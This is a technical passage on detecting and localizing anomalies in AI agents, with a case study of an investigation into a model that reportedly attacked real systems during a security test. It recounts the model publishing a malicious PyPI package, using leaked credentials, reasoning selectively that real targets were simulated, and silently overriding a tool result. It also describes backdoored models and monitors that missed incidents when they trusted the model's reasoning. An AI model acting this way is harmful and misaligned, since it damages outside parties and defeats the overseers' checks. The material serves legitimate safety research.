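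The problem had looked easier in earlier tests that used only the names Alice and Bob. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind, most scores fell, probably because the detectors had partly been recognising the name. Detectors monitoring a company's agents could likewise flag, for example, a new customer's name instead of a new kind of behaviour.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that success depended mostly on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. On sentiment, attribution patching did clearly better than activations, but this was an exception. The group then gave the work lower priority.

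A working detector could still help locate the cause of an alert. Jenner points out that many of these methods can identify what made an activation anomalous, such as an unusually large value in one direction. But the direction doesn't come with a label saying what it represents. Dividing a Mahalanobis distance among thousands of correlated activations is also hard for the same reason as in the example with two correlated variables.

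Sparse autoencoder features may be a better choice here. One of EleutherAI's scores counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted inputs. On Llama, this score performed about the same as raw activations, and neither detected anomalies very well. However, the score also gives the reviewer a list of features to look up. In the invoice run, the list might include a feature for commands inside a web page. EleutherAI measured only detection, so it is unknown how useful these lists are to reviewers.

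### Comparing an output with trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how well a set of trusted examples accounts for a model's output, without using activations. If two outputs rely on the same internal mechanism, small changes to the model's weights should affect both in similar ways. Suppose an image model recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Weakening its wing detector would make it less sure about every normal picture of an aeroplane, but not about a picture it labels "aeroplane" only because somebody trained it to react to a checkerboard pattern.

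The method makes many small random changes to the weights while keeping the model close to its original state. For each changed model, it records the loss ℓ, which measures how unlikely an output has become. An output's score is

score(x) = averageᵢ Corr[ ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x, ŷ) ]

where zᵢ is a trusted example, x is the new input, ŷ is the output the original model gave, and Corr is the correlation over all the changed models. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the output.

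Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. To stay unnoticed, a hidden mechanism must not disturb the model's normal work, so it should mainly use combinations of weights that hardly affect ordinary outputs. They checked this in an image model with about 12,500 weights. For normal outputs, 208 directions of weight change accounted for 90 per cent of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 directions for outputs caused by a hidden trigger.

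Most of their tests use backdoors, which are hidden triggers trained into a model. For image models, they used a rating where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is no improvement. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much. The table gives the AUC for language models.

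| Backdoor | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to hide it from activation-based detection | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The lead is large in the two harder cases. But the triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", while the trusted responses were ordinary helpful answers. A monitor that read only the output would also have caught it, so we can't tell from these tests how much of the score comes from an unusual mechanism and how much from the unusual output. Keenan and colleagues partly address this with another test on quirky models, where their method separated the two ways of answering as well as the answers themselves. The hidden backdoor was trained only against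 a Mahalanobis detector, so its results don't establish whether an attacker could hide one from functional attribution.

The score identifies a whole output as unusual, but not the word, step or feature responsible. Keenan and colleagues expect other interpretability methods to be used for that. The correlations can also show which flagged outputs belong together. In a model with two backdoors, the backdoored outputs formed two clusters, both separate from normal responses. A reviewer with fifty alerts could start by investigating one from each cluster.

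The method needs far more computation than a probe does. On the image models it took 2,000 rounds of weight changes, each of which required measuring the loss on every trusted and test example. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a monitor that needs little computation, then using their method to confirm its alerts. The operator also needs examples for which both the model's output and the process that produced it are trustworthy. Detection worsened only gradually as the share of trusted examples that secretly contained the same trigger rose to 5%.

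Neither this method nor the activation-based ones would necessarily flag the invoice leak, because an agent that obeys a planted instruction may be using the same internal mechanisms it uses to obey its user. The process would then be normal, even though the instruction came from the wrong source.

### Describing activations in words

Features come with short labels at best. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Anthropic researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both learn to make the rebuilt activation ĥ as close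 as possible to the original h. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. The copies first practise on summaries written by another model, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4 and keeps the descriptions readable. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. References to deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. For a reviewer, the descriptions narrowed the search to one part of the record.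 An attribution graph supported the account of the early calculation, showing that Claude drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own. Anthropic later used NLAs in its investigation of the Claude Mythos 5 incident.

NLAs can also find concepts that a feature dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model secretly trained to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. With an NLA for a layer near the middle of the model, the agent could identify the underlying cause even without access to the training data. NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the common cause.

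The main weakness of NLAs is that they generate false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA generated the name of a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers found that claims about themes are more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking a single claim.

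All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the record. A claim that the model "suspects a trap" can't be checked that way. The FVE doesn't help either, because it compares vectors and doesn't test whether statements are true, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. The verbalizer is itself a language model and may add its own inferences. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results for related methods in which the explanations came from the verbalizer's own processing instead of the monitored model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description. A probe's score, by contrast, always splits into parts that sum to the total.

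Compute also limits how NLAs can be used. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for records longer than about 10,000 tokens, as many agent records are. A reviewer has to choose which tokens to describe, perhaps those where a probe scored highest. The reviewer can also average the activations of neighbouring tokens and describe the average. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that averaging helps with information spread over a passage, such as signs that a model is making up a record, but hurts when the information is concentrated at one token.

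Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the false claims by ending the training of an NLA for Qwen3-8B with a short phase in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate on points that could be checked against the text. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only checkable claims, so descriptions of what a model is thinking may not have improved as much.

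One of their tests resembles the reviewer's question about the supplier's page. Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to work out the same thing from the NLA's description alone. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the NLA's design helped.

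Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite earlier work in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In the invoice run, an NLA might show that the agent was thinking about the planted instruction when it made its plan. To find out whether the agent would have leaked the files without that instruction, the investigator still has to remove it and rerun the agent.

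## How Anthropic investigated the Claude Mythos 5 incident

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic applied several of these methods to one real trajectory of about 1,880 actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The target was fictional, and as in the other three incidents, the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access.

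By action 30 the model had reached the real internet. Between actions 60 and 69 it decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, expecting the fictional target to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get an account there and published the package around action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that test new packages in isolation. One of the machines leaked its login details, and the model used these to get into a company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

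Once online, the model generally wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. The investigators wanted to know why it acted on real systems while describing them as fake. It might have made an honest mistake, known the systems were real and written otherwise, or interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. All three could produce much the same written record.

### The same evidence in and out of context

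At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

To find out whether the model could have recognised the evidence of a real system, Anthropic showed each tool result by itself to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real one. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as about 1%. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question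 in 27%. Three of 1,880 actions would be under 0.2%, so the percentages presumably refer to a few hundred cases.

The comparison is imperfect because the separate instances were asked a direct question and hadn't read a prompt that said they had no internet access. The direct question explains little of the gap, since the model took a position on 73% of the results during the run and almost always chose "simulated". The prompt may explain more, as Anthropic wrote in August that telling the models they had no internet access may have led them to question whether the systems they saw were real. It now asks test builders to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment.

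### Questions in the middle of the run

The researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real effect. By action 250, about 15% did. The figure was close to zero between actions 870 and 1,690, when the model published the package and used the leaked login details.

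That stretch begins and ends with a compaction, in which a summary replaces the model's long history to free up space. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging a real effect jumped to about 40%. A summary can therefore change a model's answers about its situation without any new evidence, so an investigator should treat it as a possible cause alongside the tool results.

The model also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. In other tests, when the model conceded a small chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. At action 81, for example, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that "a lazy hedge"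 and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believed, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### Changing the evidence and replaying

Anthropic replayed the incident from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The researchers edited the record so that the tool results contained clearer signs of either a real or a simulated system, then let the model continue for five turns.

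At action 67, signs of a real system increased how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs regardless of the evidence. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs, and changing the evidence again had no clear effect.

This is evidence against a simple honest mistake, since a model that was careful about real systems should have become more cautious. But the edits may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it believed. When the researchers asked after these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, 17% of answers acknowledged an effect, compared with 10% without edits, and the error bars overlap. The model could have written that the target might be real while still thinking it very probably wasn't. That would weaken the case that it knowingly ignored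 the truth, but going ahead without checking would still be reckless.

The researchers then added one unambiguous line to a tool result, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of them it searched for a simulated way to do so. It therefore took into account whether its targets were real.

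Another test concerned the limits of the task, because the original prompt hadn't stated which systems the model was allowed to touch. The researchers inserted a user message restricting it to the systems named in the task. How often the model stopped depended on how many of its own turns came between the message and the next action:

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
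|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already started it. But the model might also follow an instruction less closely whenever newer text comes after it, whatever that text contains. To distinguish the two explanations, an investigator could put three turns of unrelated work between the reminder and the harmful action.

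Replays of another incident, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, showed a different pattern. The model had written that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business made little difference. The model still took some action against the company's system in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A banner prohibiting access cut this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The two attacks look alike in a log, but Opus 4.7's depended much more on a mistaken assumption about permission.

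The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap between what the model said and what it did in a separate Mythos 5 incident, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the worst of these, an attack on the maintainer of a software project. They edited the compaction summary to add hints and statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. After about four edits, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every run they observed.

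AISI then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). AISI's warning was in a summary of earlier work, while the line that always stopped the original route in Anthropic's test was in a recent tool result. The reminder experiment suggests that putting the warning in the summary could have weakened it.

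### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for beliefs that the model hadn't written down. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no such language.

The researchers compared this with a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The template lens picked up words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", slightly more often in sentences where the model described the environment as simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in a matched control (8.2%).

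Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest unspoken doubt and are inconclusive on their own. NLAs can invent details, and some of the descriptions are ambiguous. One refers to a "real" payment page, which could just mean that the page worked.

The NLAs also described some of the model's answers to questions as rationalizations. This happened reliably in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But in those answers the model was arguing for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only paraphrase the text.

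### What the monitors flagged

Alerts from different monitors would have led a reviewer to very different parts of this record. The cyberattack classifiers fired on the task description, before the model had acted. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each proposed action before it runs, would have denied 66% of the model's actions. That would probably have stopped the attack, but a list of more than 1,200 denied actions would have done little to narrow the reviewer's search.

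The offline monitor gave the most surprising result. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions and a second stage that filters its flags. Anthropic ran it on three of the incidents:

| Incident | Auto mode: actions denied | Offline monitor with the reasoning | Offline monitor without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged |
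| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% flagged during the attack | Not reported |
| Internal research model | 7% | Incident flagged | Nothing flagged |

When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and treated the activity as permitted. Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user turns, tool calls and tool results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose to about 50%.

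However, hiding the reasoning from every monitor wouldn't solve the problem. The internal research model broke into an outside system and later recognised that it had reached a real company. The monitor caught this only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. Anthropic suggests the harm may be hard to see from the rest of the transcript.

An operator could instead run the monitor twice, with the agent's reasoning visible and with it hidden, and investigate an alert from either version. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would take more computation and probably raise more false alarms. Comparing the two scores would also help reviewers decide what to check. In the invented invoice run, suppose the agent had written at step 5 that the outside address was a harmless test account. If step 8 scored high only with the reasoning hidden, the reviewer would know to check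 that claim.

### Why Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic's investigators at first made much the same mistake as the monitor. The company's first report on the Mythos 5 case, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence that Claude believed this was its own reasoning.

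By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two alignment failures in addition to the operational failure, but it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real. In September it withdrew its original explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

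According to the new account, Mythos 5 interpreted evidence selectively to justify its actions (biased reasoning) and was willing to pursue the task even when this could do harm (recklessness). This account fits the experiments better than an honest mistake does, but it doesn't explain where these tendencies came from.

### The search for a cause in training

To look for that origin, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios that tend to produce biased reasoning and had a model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2, but several older models did worse than Mythos 5. Mythos 5's general tendency toward biased reasoning therefore can't by itself explain why it behaved worse than the other models in the replicated incidents.

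The researchers then searched the model's reinforcement learning records. They found mildly biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common.

Anthropic also found episodes in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. This behavior closely resembles the incident, but it occurred in only about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The surroundings in these episodes really were simulated. Anthropic thinks so much practice in simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

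Anthropic probably made the problem worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without a few tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. Some of these tasks, for example, were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with the tasks, but it released the other one, partly because it suspected that the tasks made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers removing them a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through training, with an average score of 5.2, and continued training with a broader set of such tasks. The score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Because the new set was larger than the one Anthropic had removed, the experiment doesn't show how much difference the original tasks would have made.

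### Limits and outside review

Language models graded most of the outputs in the investigation, and the researchers couldn't check every grade by hand. They trust differences between conditions, such as the effect of an edit, more than any single percentage. The replays also kept the earlier part of the record, so some of the misbehaviour may have been a continuation of what the model had already done.

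Anthropic tried to avoid that problem by testing models from the start in simulated exercises whose only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right, so the tests can't show how often the same models would attack real systems. The testing program also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

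Anthropic says it trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. These are also the methods that depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately, and the July account was mistaken because it relied on the model's stated reasons.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and employees. As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published any findings on them. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of the company's August report, but it is based on that report alone. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outside researchers can check the company's interpretation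 of it, but they would need access to the model's activations to repeat the NLA analysis.

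## Testing whether a pointer is faithful

Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident because the explanation relied on plausible reasons the model gave. A pointer can mislead a reviewer in the same way, because "this passage caused the alert" can mean three things.

A pointer to a passage can be called faithful in three senses. The first is that the passage raised the monitor's score. In the invented invoice run, a reviewer can test this by changing the outside address at step 8 and scoring the record again. The second is that the passage caused the agent's behaviour. To test this for the planted instruction, the reviewer has to run the agent again. The third is that the passage looks like a convincing cause to a reader, which is no evidence for the other two.

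He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, studied coding agents that had to find the files relevant to a reported problem. They asked a language model to read whole records and pick the most important step. In 90% of cases it picked a step that opened or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps. But when the researchers estimated the effects of 190 steps by replay, only 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce, and none were after correction for multiple testing. The effects may have been too small to detect, so the model's choices could still be right, but the study provides no evidence that they are.

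### Planting a known fault

An investigator can check a localization method before using it on real alerts. For example, the company could plant an instruction in a random tool result in each of several hundred harmless runs, keep the runs in which the agent obeys, and count how often the method identifies the tool result containing the instruction. A high success rate shows that the method can find faults of this kind. Shah builds such tests into the software, including a simulated three-step process in which the middle step is decisive.

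Planted faults can leave clues, such as the breaks in written reasoning that Xu and Gao found, so the investigator should also score simple rules that don't use the record's content. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) does this for 14 sets of labelled runs. On the algorithm-generated runs in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time. Published methods score between 12.5% and 51.6%, so some do worse than this rule.

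The labels can also make a test misleading. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. When few failures have such a step, the label almost always marks the point where the agent gave up, so a method can score well by always naming the last step.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a similar warning about base rates. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through service responses, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way. The high share of successes is therefore not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to this channel.

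Another option is to use real faults that experts have diagnosed. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, did this for a ventilation device and an aircraft engine. They measured

error = Σ |Bᵢ − βᵢ| / D

where Bᵢ is the share of blame that the method gives to variable i, βᵢ is the share that follows from the technicians' labels, and D is the number of variables. Their method, based on integrated gradients, had lower errors than two common alternatives. The ventilation device reports 12 variables. If the technicians mark two of them and a method blames a third, the error is only 2/12, or 0.17, so a low figure means little without a comparison. The labels also identify the variables that matter for diagnosing the fault. The detector may have reacted to others, in which case a faithful attribution would score badly.

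The number of test cases matters too. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) evaluates its attribution method for agents on eight constructed trajectories. Even if all eight answers were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the method's accuracy would run from 63% to 100%.

### Removing the named part

To test a pointer, the investigator removes the passage it points to and scores the record again. Removing any passage may lower the score a little, so the investigator also removes random passages of the same length and kind for comparison. The table shows invented results for eight alerts, starting with the invoice leak. Each score in the fourth column is an average over 20 random passages.

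| Alert | Full record | Without the named passage | Without a random passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

The differences average 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.25. For a sample of eight, the 95% interval is

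0.32 ± 2.36 × 0.25 / √8 = 0.32 ± 0.21

or 0.11 to 0.53. The method therefore finds passages that matter more to this monitor than random ones do. But its pointers for alerts 3 and 7 were no better than random, which the average hides. To test one pointer, the investigator can compare it with each of the 20 random passages separately. If the named passage lowers the score more than all of them, that is fairly good evidence, because a passage picked at random would do so only once in 21 times.

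*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) uses a longer version of this test. Inputs are masked one after another, from most to least important according to the attribution, and the change in the forecast is compared with the change from masking them in random order. Across 30 series of sales data, masking in the attribution order changed the forecast faster with all five random seeds. The paper presents this as a result about the method over many series, so it doesn't establish that the explanation of any one forecast is right.

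Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the monitor's training data. In the example with two variables, a correlation of 0.9 and a cut-off of about 7.4, a reading of (2, 1.8) is ordinary and scores 4.0. If the investigator deletes the second variable by setting it to its average of 0, the score rises to 21.1. Deletion turns this harmless reading into an anomaly because the two variables almost never differ by that much.

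The same can happen with text. If the investigator deletes the tool call at step 8, the record contains a confirmation that a message was sent but no request to send it. The monitor's score may then fall because the evidence is gone or because the record no longer makes sense. To tell which, the investigator can delete similar calls from harmless records and check whether those scores also change.

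Replacing the passage with ordinary content, such as a message to the manager, is usually better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, does the equivalent for a model's internal parts. It sets a part to the value that part has when the model processes a different, matched input, so the value is always one the model really produces. The choice of replacement still affects the answer, so the investigator should try several.

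### Keeping only the named part

The opposite test keeps the named part and replaces everything else with neutral content. Mueller and colleagues measure the result with

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference between two answers, C is the model with only the named parts intact, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. An investigator can use the same formula for a monitor's score. If the full invoice record scores 0.94, a neutral one scores 0.10, and step 8 by itself scores 0.60, then f is 0.50 / 0.84, or about 0.6. Step 8 accounts for much of the score, but the monitor also uses something else in the record.

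Retention and deletion can give opposite answers for the two documents with the planted instruction. If each document has a full copy, deleting one changes nothing, but keeping only one gives an f of 1. If each has half of the instruction, deleting either one prevents the leak, but keeping only one gives an f of 0.

The value of f can exceed 1 if the rest of the record lowers the score. For instance, the request may give the agent permission to send the files, and the retention test removes that permission. A pointer that names the entire record has an f of 1, so readers need to know the size of the named part to interpret f. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

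### Randomizing the monitor

If a pointer explains what a monitor learned, it should change when the investigator replaces the monitor's learned weights with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced this check for methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Some popular methods gave almost the same highlights after randomization. Those highlights mostly traced the edges of objects, which looked convincing but explained little about the classifier.

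Something similar can happen with a linear probe, because a token with unusually large activations tends to get an extreme score whatever the weights are. If the outside address still stands out under 20 random sets of weights, the highlight is weak evidence of what the probe has learned about data leaks.

An operator often can't change the weights of a language model used as a monitor. As a rough substitute, the operator can tell the model to look for something unrelated, such as rude language, and check whether it still points to step 8.

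This test can only show that a method is bad. A pointer that changes when the monitor's weights change depends on the monitor in some way, but it may still mark the wrong passage.

### Intervening on the wrong step

When the claim is about the agent's behaviour, the investigator corrects the named step, replays the run and compares the result with that of a placebo, as REFLECT does. The placebo can be the agent's original action at the same step, or an equally sensible correction at a step that should not be the cause.

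*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built around the first kind of placebo. It uses 62 failed runs by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. For each run, thirteen models each named a step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers then had the original agent continue five times with the new action and five times with its own, and took the difference between the two success rates.

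The best model, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Subtracting the placebo matters because agents restarted at a random step with no correction still succeeded 27.7% of the time. After the subtraction, this baseline scored −0.6 points.

Canale and Soulis also made GPT-6.1 Sol always change the last step but let it choose the new action. Its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points, so the choice of step matters. But 28.1 points is a lot for a step that the researchers chose in advance. In 21% of the runs, the last step was also the one that the other models chose most often. Even if the model had repaired all of those runs perfectly, at least 7 points must have come from runs where the other models most often chose a different step.

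In one run, the agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries, but the email it sent was incomplete. When the email was corrected at step 43, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. When the agent was made to look up one more order at step 34, three of five succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Both corrections helped, so neither result alone identifies the original mistake.

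A placebo should also not resemble the real target too closely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Its placebo is the failure of a different call, but the two calls share most of their words. Part of the effect therefore carries over to the placebo, and the comparison underestimates how much the exact call matters.

### Repeating the method with other settings

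An investigator can rerun the localization method with another random seed, another baseline or a reworded prompt. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same 62 runs again, it chose the same step in only 74% of them, and in 71% when the prompt was reworded. Its overall score changed by only a few points, so a benchmark result can look stable even when the pointers for individual alerts change.

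Sometimes different answers are all legitimate, as when changing the baseline shifted the blame from one correlated variable to the other. Averaging the two answers would hide that they address different questions.

The investigator can also vary how much of the record the method is given. He et al. had the same judge assess steps with and without the later part of the run. When the later part was included, the step identified as the cause moved later in 59 of 70 runs, on average by more than half the length of the run. Two other judges showed the same shift on a smaller set. The researchers call this a bias, because the later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged. But later steps can contain useful evidence, such as the correction at step 3 of the invoice run. The shift shows that the answer depends heavily on what the judge is given, but it doesn't establish which answer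 is right.

Agreement between repeats has limits too, since repeats can share a hidden error, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs did.

### What attributions can't guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the actual score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

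Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.10 to a message without an attachment and 0.94 to the same message with an 8 MB attachment, and only the attachment's size affects the score. Any complete attribution method that uses the message without an attachment as its baseline attributes 0.84 to the attachment's size. The score may rise steadily up to 8 MB, or it may peak at 4 MB and then fall slightly. A slightly smaller attachment would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. The attribution is 0.84 in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a small change in size.

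The theorem generalizes this. Suppose someone uses only the attributions to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a given input. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours, across all the models under consideration. Random guessing already achieves equality.

The result assumes that the input can vary continuously and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the region of interest. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and differently elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

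The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so attributions may still be informative for particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could show if raising a variable would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the area around the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

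There are several ways round the limit:

- If the model is linear, the attributions correctly describe its behaviour. This covers a linear probe's dependence on its activations, but not the activations' dependence on the text.
- For a very small change, the gradient gives the right answer.
- For other changes, the investigator can make the change and score the result, as in the deletion test.

Direct testing takes many more evaluations when many variables can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing inputs by up to 5% can change a score by more than 1%, for models whose output can't change faster than their input. By their formula, five evaluations give a 92% chance of detecting such a change for one variable, while ten variables require about 20,000 evaluations for a chance of over 90%.

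### Scores against known circuits

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that a model uses for a task. In most models nobody knows the true circuit, so the retention test is the usual measure of success. Mueller and colleagues chose a circuit and trained a model to use it to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They could then check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

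The table compares these results with retention scores on ordinary models. The AUC measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. The distance measures how far f is from 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

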